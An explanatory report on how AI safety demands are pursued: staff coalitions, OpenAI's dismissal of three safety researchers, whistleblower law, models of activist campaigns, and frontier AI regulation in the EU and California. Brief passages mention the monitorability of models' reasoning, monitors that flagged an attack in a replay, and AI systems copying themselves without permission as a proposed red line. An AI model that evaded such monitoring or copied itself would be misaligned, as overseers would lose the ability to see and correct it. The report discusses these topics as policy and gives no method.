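Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition had begun as a small private project. According to the Irish Times, it aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people staying in their jobs ask how to use their leverage.

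Holding a company to an existing promise is easier in some ways than winning a new one. Managers can hardly call a measure unreasonable if they have already announced it, and staff do not need to agree on new demands. Staff can also often tell whether the company is doing the work, which outsiders may not find out for months. But a company can rewrite a voluntary promise, as Google did with its principles. This approach also leaves out dangers that no company has promised to address.

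Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post that draws on conversations with organisers, suggests that a staff group could demand a deadline for companies to bring in the independent evaluators they promised in September, information about how a company divides its computing power between projects, and better protection against unfair dismissal. The post also argues that executives who mean what they say should welcome the pressure, because they struggle to make believable promises when nobody inside the company can enforce them. A staff group that would protest publicly at a broken promise partly solves that problem.

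Staff at two companies could agree not to build a risky kind of model as long as the other group also refused. Their employers could not easily make such a deal. Astral Codex Ten expects agreements between staff to attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, but concedes that some might be legally borderline. Developers without a staff group, such as DeepSeek in China, could also still build such models.

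The Coalition had no known victories by the end of 2026, but it was only a few months old, and much of its work, such as supporting individual employees, may never become public. Google DeepMind's British staff organised in a more traditional way, by voting to unionise. According to Lovely, this was the first such vote at a frontier developer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning overseers can tell what a model is doing from its visible reasoning and actions.

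Hindustan Times gives the fullest account. In September OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

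They published a letter on 8 October with three recommendations, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's position before the letter | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise to embed outside auditors | Altman had made the promise on 12 September | It was finalising contracts with assessors |
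| Preserve the monitorability of frontier models | Its chief scientist had warned publicly that monitorability was declining | The whole industry, including OpenAI, needs to commit to this |
| Support open discussion with outside safety groups, and say clearly how staff may work with them | Many of its researchers already worked with such groups | Debate is welcome and happens every day; no new rules |

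The company agreed with nearly everything in the letter, but may not have changed its position as a result. The first recommendation repeated a promise OpenAI had already made, and the second was close to what its chief scientist had been saying. The most specific new request was for clear rules on contact with outsiders, and OpenAI's reply did not include any. Later that month, OpenAI said it had run a trial with assessors from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI was already negotiating contracts, so the letter probably did not start the process, though it may have made withdrawing harder.

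Whether the dismissals were retaliation is still disputed. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no written reason and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove her access. OpenAI later told reporters it had no problem with the access itself.

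OpenAI denies retaliating. It says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes. A spokeswoman said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, the messaging app involved, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has not described the further breach, so nobody outside the company can assess it. But the company had tolerated a good deal of open criticism. thezvi records that shortly before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The hundreds of OpenAI staff who signed the July statement did not lose their jobs over it. If the company did punish the three researchers for their safety work, their close contact with outsiders is a more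 likely trigger than public criticism.

The effect on other staff may be the same whatever the reason. Korbak told reporters that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise concerns. He was not a neutral witness, but researchers who don't know what is allowed have good reason to avoid anything that might not be.

The dispute also brought in new allies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

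Their letter described an earlier demand that had failed. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees privately warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, and OpenAI acted only after the attack had become a public disaster. Constantin also reports that OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the attack, and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees may have had different monitoring in mind, but the replay suggests their request was useful.

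### Which demands does American law protect?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", in which employees, with or without a union, act together to improve their pay or working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. Two researchers who jointly ask for better treatment could have the same protection.

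However, many safety demands are not about working conditions. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that employees can also appeal to legislators about matters that affect them as workers, but it warned that the connection to their work can become too remote. A demand for whistleblower protection or more staff on the safety team is fairly easy to connect to the job, but a demand for an international slowdown is much harder. Astral Codex Ten says it would probably not work to argue that working conditions would suffer if AI destroyed the world, because the harm has to affect the workplace more than everything else. It suggests starting with the risk that automated research will eliminate researchers' jobs, which is plainly a workplace issue and might interest colleagues who are not worried about extinction.

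Employees can still strike over an issue unrelated to their jobs, but the company may fire them for it. According to the blog, this matters little for top researchers because they are too hard to replace. That is probably true of a few dozen people acting together, but the OpenAI case shows that a company can part with three.

The Act also excludes supervisors, which it defines as people who can use their own judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline or direct other employees, or effectively recommend such steps. Courts exclude managers who set company policy too. Many of the best-known signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* run teams or whole companies, so they probably had the least protection under this law, though they were also the hardest to dismiss. A junior researcher who directs only AI agents should still count as an employee, because the definition concerns authority over other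 employees.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report either a breach of that law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The signers of the 2024 letter had asked companies for a similar channel.

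The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may not be protected. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists or to outside groups such as METR. The 2024 signers had wanted to be able to go public if other channels failed.

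The California law does make retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can show that a dismissal was retaliation. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave a different reason, which she denies. Under the law, an employee needs to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

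A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies and their independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect them when they report security weaknesses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November.

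Another bill could weaken staff's existing protection. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, belonged to a package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. California's whistleblower rules are part of one of those laws, so the package might have removed them too. Lau and colleagues report that the draft Representative Lori Trahan was preparing in November would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change.

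## How do campaigners choose their targets and the size of their demands?

Campaigners outside AI companies cannot withhold labour, so they need other threats. They must also decide which company to press and how much to ask of it.

### A model of campaigns against companies

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005; journal version 2007) sets out an influential theory of how campaigners choose their targets and the size of their demands. Many of its examples come from the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group that found companies more responsive to public opinion than some legislatures.

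In their model, the campaigner picks a target and makes it an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for agreeing and a harm for refusing. The reward might be public praise or a promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be protests that damage its brand or make it harder to hire students. Some companies refuse on principle. The rest agree if

*cost of the demand ≤ reward + harm.*

If a campaigner can offer a company praise worth 10 and threaten it with harm worth 30, the company will accept a demand that costs it up to 40. Baron and Diermeier assume that the campaigner knows these figures and so makes a demand that costs the company exactly 40.

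Real campaigners have to guess what a demand would cost the company, which makes larger demands riskier. Suppose the company accepts any demand that costs it 40 or less, and the campaigner's estimate could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A demand with an estimated cost of 20 always succeeds, because its true cost cannot exceed 40. A demand estimated at 30 succeeds 75 per cent of the time, one at 40 succeeds half the time, and one at 50 succeeds a quarter of the time. If the campaigner values each demand at its estimated cost, the four are worth 20, 22.5, 20 and 12.5 on average. The demand estimated at 30 is therefore the best of the four, although the one at 20 is safer and those at 40 and 50 are more ambitious.

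Campaigners can back a larger demand with a larger threat, but they need the means to carry out the threat. RAN expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, out of an annual budget of at most $2.5 million. Companies can also fight back, and in the model they fight harder against a more aggressive campaign. They are especially likely to fight if they expect the campaigner to raise the demand after winning. A campaigner known for sticking to its original demand has to ask for less, but a responsive company will then give in without a fight.

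### Why the most responsive company may come first

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the campaigner cares a great deal about how likely a company is to respond, so the company that behaves worst may not be the best one to start with. The table applies one of their formulas, with invented numbers, to three companies that differ only in how likely they are to respond.

| Chance that the company is responsive | Reward | Harm threatened | Size of demand | Campaigner's expected gain |
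|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The most responsive company faces the largest demand and the largest threat. Campaigners pay for protests and advertisements only if the company refuses, so they can afford to make larger threats against a company that will probably agree. In this version of the model, the company's current behaviour doesn't affect the campaigner's gain.

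RAN followed similar reasoning when it chose Ford as the carmaker to target in its climate campaign, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had a single prominent brand, other groups were already pressing it, and its chairman, Bill Ford, was thought to sympathise with environmental causes. The company had also broken a promise to improve the fuel economy of its large cars. But Ford's cars had the worst average fuel economy of any American maker's, so the example only partly shows campaigners putting a target's responsiveness ahead of its bad behaviour.

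Anthropic may be in a similar position among AI developers, since it advertises its caution and employs many people who care about safety. Wiblin reports that after critics attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill, the company agreed to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. He still wants states to be able to halt dangerous training, and he urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure.

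Targeting the most responsive companies can backfire, because it gives a company that would have given way a reason to look stubborn. Baron and Diermeier suggest that such a company might sue regulators or lobby against new rules to build a tough reputation. An AI developer could likewise publish fewer safety promises so that nobody can accuse it of breaking them.

A company can also prevent a campaign by improving first, just as it might prevent a law. In the table's middle row, a voluntary change of 5 would leave the campaigner as well off as demanding 20 with an even chance of success. The company would make that change to avoid harm worth 10. But it has to trust the campaigner not to demand more later, and even a trustworthy campaigner cannot make promises for other groups.

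### From one company to the next

Campaigners often press one company at a time, even when they want to change a whole industry. Consumers can easily avoid one brand of petrol, for example, but few can stop buying petrol. The first company to concede may also help press the others, because it now has higher costs than its rivals. When Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network's demands about the projects it financed, its chief executive offered to urge Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase to do the same. Citigroup had held out for three years, but Bank of America conceded immediately and JP Morgan Chase after a year.

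Campaigners can also put pressure on a company through its customers. The timber company Boise Cascade was little known to the public, so RAN first pressed the businesses that sold or used its products. The home improvement chain Home Depot agreed to phase out timber from old forests. Its competitor Lowe's then agreed before RAN ran any advertisements against it, and Boise Cascade eventually stopped logging in old forests. Frontier developers also sell to many well-known businesses, so a campaign could ask banks or hospitals to buy only models that outsiders have tested.

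### Demands for a halt

The best-known AI campaigns have made very large demands with little threat behind them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories, in an open letter, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If companies did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but they did not say what they would do to a company that refused.

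No major developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so the company may have met the demand for a while without changing its plans. Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signers, launched a rival developer, xAI, that July. The letter attracted a great deal of attention and probably did more to change the public debate than to slow any company.

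In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. This demand was narrower than a six-month pause in one way, because developers could keep building less powerful systems, but it would last much longer. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement set no deadline or penalty, and no major government has adopted the ban.

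The idea has since reached American politics. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates had avoided saying whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause. They may fear angering either side, which suggests that the demand has become harder to ignore but still has few powerful backers.

Groups that want to halt advanced AI development sometimes ask for less. Pause AI, founded in 2023, wants an international agency that would allow developers to train powerful general-purpose models only if they could guarantee safety, but it has organised protests over much smaller demands. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked British politicians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which the governing Labour Party had already promised. More than 100 had agreed by December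 2025. It was easy for them to agree, however, and Parliament would still have to pass a law.

### Demands for agreed limits

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for less than a halt. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signers, including some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Their suggested examples included controlling nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without permission.

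A developer gives up little by accepting a limit of this kind if it never intended to cross the line, so companies have less reason to resist it than a halt. Countries have also agreed on comparable bans before, such as the one on biological weapons. But the signers left the exact limits to negotiators. Two governments could both oppose AI systems that copy themselves and still disagree about which test results show that a model can copy itself.

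The deadline made it easier to tell whether the campaign had succeeded. No such agreement was known by late 2026. The signers had not threatened governments with any consequence for missing the date beyond the embarrassment of ignoring them.

### Demands that companies keep their promises

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety report. It published a six-page document about three weeks later, and more detail at the end of April. Critics said this broke a promise Google made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google argued that an experimental release did not yet require a report.

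TIME reported in August that Pause AI had protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and that 60 British parliamentarians had then signed its open letter. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that tested each model and say when they tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

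xAI did worse than Google that July, when it released its Grok 4 model with no safety report at all. But Google had made a specific promise, and its AI laboratory was in London, where protesters and British politicians could easily reach it. The main threat was to Google's reputation, and accusing it of breaking its word was probably more damaging than accusing it of failing to do something it had never promised.

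Google published safety documents around the time it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and named several outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. This was close to what the campaigners wanted, but they may not have caused it. By then, Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish similar information.

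The Midas Project continuously monitors whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. It has tracked whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, and it watches for unannounced changes to their policies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI disagreed with this reading. By then, California law required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a complaint about a broken promise could also lead to a fine.

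### Broad coalitions

Some campaigners try to increase pressure by bringing together groups that rarely cooperate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, was one such attempt. The Center for AI Safety notes that it has five high-level principles, which TechCrunch listed at the time as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding companies accountable. The principles cover some severe demands, including a similar ban on superintelligence.

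The declaration did not threaten any company and is not known to have won any concessions. It may have helped by getting these groups used to working together. At least six of its backers signed a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations.

The September letter was much narrower. The groups said they expected, at a minimum, binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluation of advanced models, and federal rules that left states free to go further. They called whistleblower protection and child safety worthwhile but did not make them conditions.

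Campaigners also adjust their demands to suit the person they are addressing. In a letter to President Trump, a group of conservatives, including Bannon and people from the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, asked only that he order safety tests before companies release frontier models, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They compared this to existing controls on nuclear material and aircraft. Both institutes had endorsed the broader declaration, so at least some of the signers probably asked Trump for what they thought he might grant rather than for everything they wanted.

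### Threats to candidates

Politicians seeking votes have more to lose from an advocacy campaign just before an election. On 7 October 2026, for example, the advocacy group Guardrails Action warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to AI safety regulation (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

The same day, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with the same aim, announced it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that all three candidates had support from Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. Two were Republicans and one a Democrat, so candidates of both parties had reason to take the threat seriously.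 Wimbish reports that teachers' and academics' unions helped set up Guardrails Alliance.

The sum was small compared with the industry's spending, and the threat relied mainly on voters' hostility to AI companies. In a poll by Guardrails Action and the research group Data for Progress, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate with money from AI super PACs (Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*). The poll served its sponsor's campaign, and people who dislike a candidate's donors may still vote for the candidate.

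The November election results do not settle whether such threats work. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates supported by Public First, a group that favours stricter rules, won. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, but many of the winners were in safe seats. Guardrails Action's letter came out less than four weeks before the vote, when many candidates had already chosen their positions.

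Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee that they will keep their promises. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Candidates backed by safety groups could change their minds too.

Two days after the election, more than 50 groups followed up with a letter to the Democratic leaders in Congress. They wanted the committees that deal with AI to be chaired only by people who support binding rules, oppose weakening state laws, and refuse money from technology super PACs. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, recorded no reply. Refusing such money had been a separate demand in April, when the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a coalition letter asking Democrats to reject the industry's support.

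### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

People who call for a halt to AI development sometimes argue that their demand helps even if nobody grants it, because it makes smaller demands look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. A radical group can also have the opposite effect by putting people off the whole cause.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group and also read about a second group in the same movement, which was radical in only some versions. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified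 with them more.

A radical agenda did not have this effect on its own. The experiments are weak evidence that calling for a ban on superintelligence makes outside testing more popular, because the groups that want a ban mostly use petitions and lawful protests. The researchers also measured people's attitudes to a group just after they had read about it, not whether a company or government granted a group's demands.

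A real campaign provides some supporting evidence. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same British adults before and afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not clearly change.

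Six other experiments, by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in 2020, found that people consistently gave less support to movements that used more extreme protests. This is compatible with the 2022 result, since a radical group can lose support while making more moderate groups look better. But the moderate groups benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radical one.

Radical demands can cause a backlash even without radical tactics. In 2021 Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich compared arguments for treating farm animals better with arguments for ending the use of animals altogether. Both made people doubt their justifications for eating meat. But the moderate arguments had no significant effect on actions such as donating or signing a petition, and the radical ones may have made people less willing to act.

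Companies may respond to radical campaigns differently from the public. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes how pressure from the Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the office supplies company Staples. Suppose a company expects a radical campaign to cost it 30, and a partnership with a moderate group would cost 12 but reduce that damage to 10. The partnership would leave the company 8 better off, whereas without the radical campaign it would leave the company 12 worse off.

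AI campaigners might benefit in the same way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signers of the July staff statement did not want a pause. A company or politician who fears a ban may find those signers easier to deal with. But nobody has tested whether demands for a halt made the statement more acceptable, and some officials may see both as versions of the same unwelcome demand.

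The AI industry has also faced a backlash. The group Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary in June 2026. His defeat mobilised supporters of regulation, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees protested.

### The cage-free egg campaigns

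Animal welfare groups have followed the company-by-company approach more closely than AI campaigners have. From about 2015, groups such as The Humane League asked food companies only to stop using eggs from caged hens by a stated date. They pressed caterers, restaurant chains and supermarkets in turn, threatened reluctant ones with protests and bad publicity, and praised those that agreed. Hundreds of companies agreed within a few years.

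The groups also kept checking whether companies met their pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of about 100 of these groups, has reported in recent years that around nine in ten companies whose deadlines had passed had met them. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years and finished early. In the United States, the share of laying hens kept without cages grew from roughly 12 per cent in 2016 to about 40 per cent in 2024.

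The record is less impressive than the fulfilment rate makes it look. The rate is a share of companies rather than eggs, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a huge supermarket group. The American supermarket chain Kroger replaced its pledge to be fully cage-free by 2025 with a target of about 70 per cent by 2030. Several states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies would have had to change anyway.

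AI campaigners could copy parts of this method by asking each frontier developer to publish a full safety report on the day it releases a model, then publishing a list of those that did. The Gemini campaign came close to this, and the Midas Project already keeps similar records.

The larger AI safety demands are harder to compare with those of cage-free egg campaigns. A food company can count its cage-free eggs, but there is no comparable count of how safe a model is, and a developer can publish a report on time with very little in it. Food companies could also switch by paying a supplier somewhat more for an ordinary product, whereas an AI developer that agrees to delay a model might lose its lead, and no supplier can solve that problem for it.

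Partial success is worth much less in AI than in campaigns against eggs from caged hens. If half of all food companies stop buying these eggs, many hens benefit even if the other companies never change. But the remaining frontier developers may still build a dangerous system after half have agreed not to. Egg campaigners could also give companies a decade to change, while a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

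## How do governments decide what to require first?

Governments can order developers to comply, but most that have acted on frontier AI began by asking companies for promises or requiring them to do little more than publish information.

Governments require disclosure first partly because they know less than the companies. To write a rule about dangerous models, officials need to know what the models can do, which tests would reveal it and what safeguards would cost, and developers hold most of that information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes scientists who call this an "evidence dilemma", because early measures may turn out to be unnecessary but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A disclosure rule costs companies little if the danger proves small, and otherwise gives officials grounds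 for a stricter rule.

Governments can also get promises quickly. The White House announced commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

A request from a government carries more weight than the same request from a campaigner, because a company that refuses may face a law it likes less. This threat works only if the company thinks a law is possible. American officials have struggled to convince companies of that, since Congress has passed no general law on AI safety.

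### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how to combine persuasion with force. It describes a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, and the regulator tries it first and uses it most. The next levels are warnings, fines and criminal penalties, in that order, and the top is the loss of the company's licence. A regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

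Suppose a developer saves 10 units by skipping a required test. A warning costs it 1, a fine costs it 8, and a ban on selling the model costs it 100. If the regulator can only warn and fine, the developer will skip the test, because both penalties together cost less than testing. A regulator that could only impose a ban would also struggle to deter the developer, which knows that few officials would take a popular product off the market over one missed test.

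With all three, the regulator can warn and then fine, after which the threat of a ban is more credible. If the developer sees even a one-in-five chance of a ban, it expects to lose 20 by refusing the test, so it runs the test and the regulator doesn't need to impose a ban.

The pyramid therefore needs a severe penalty at the top and credible steps below it. It also needs a regulator that can detect breaches, has the staff to pursue them, and will deal with the same companies again. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that officials who spend years persuading an industry may come to share its views, so they proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue.

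The most important objection for AI is that the regulator escalates only after a company has misbehaved. In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argued that gradual escalation is unsuitable where there is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage, which many people who press for AI safety commitments fear. A government could still start gently on most subjects, such as reporting, but set firm rules immediately for the few dangers that could cause such damage.

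### From Washington to Brussels

In the 2023 White House commitments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Other companies joined later. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and they had no deadlines or penalties. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate he favoured a licensing agency for powerful models, but the commitments did not include one.

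That October, President Biden made part of this a legal duty. His executive order used a 1950 defence production law to require developers to report safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the order because legislators in several states and in Congress copied it.

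At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company also promised, as the White House version had not required, to define which risks were intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. But the companies could set their own thresholds and withhold commercially sensitive details.

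The European Union was the first to back such promises with penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice of July 2025 explains how they can comply. Developers who sign the code agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to report serious incidents within days.

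Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

The final code contains several concessions. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified people. Developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

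The Commission's timetable closely followed the pyramid. It said that for the first year after the duties took effect, it would work with signatories and would not treat incomplete compliance as a broken commitment. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, it can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

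### California's two bills

California tried to start with much more demanding requirements. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, with votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The table compares the main provisions. Those for the first bill come from the text that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

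| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Written before training, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published and followed, with no minimum standard | Weakened |
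| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | No requirement | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developer describes its use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly after actual injury | Weakened |
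| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Narrowed |
| Large cloud customers | Cloud company must identify them and ask about their plans | No requirement | Dropped |
| Regulator | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state agencies | Dropped |
| Top penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million | Cut |
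| Public computing cluster | State to plan one | State to plan one | Kept |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. With the penalty cut to $1 million, a large developer may find it cheaper to pay than to delay a launch, though the harm to its reputation from a public finding that it broke the law could be much greater than the fine.

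SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A large developer that significantly changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must follow its published framework, but it can lower the standards in it as long as it explains why.

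### Who changed position, and why?

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not fully explain why he later signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold that limits its main duties to even fewer developers.

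The more important change was probably in what the bill required companies to do, and it no longer allowed the state to keep a product off the market. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report heavily emphasized transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. Newsom could therefore present the bill as the result of his own process.

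In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047. After winning some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that it would prefer a federal rule but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. It also pointed out that leading developers already did much of what SB 53 required, so the bill would cost Anthropic little and would stop rivals from abandoning the same practices.

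OpenAI changed its position later. It had opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how the company proposed a "reverse federalism" in June 2026 that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI still preferred a national rule but was now willing to base it on state laws.

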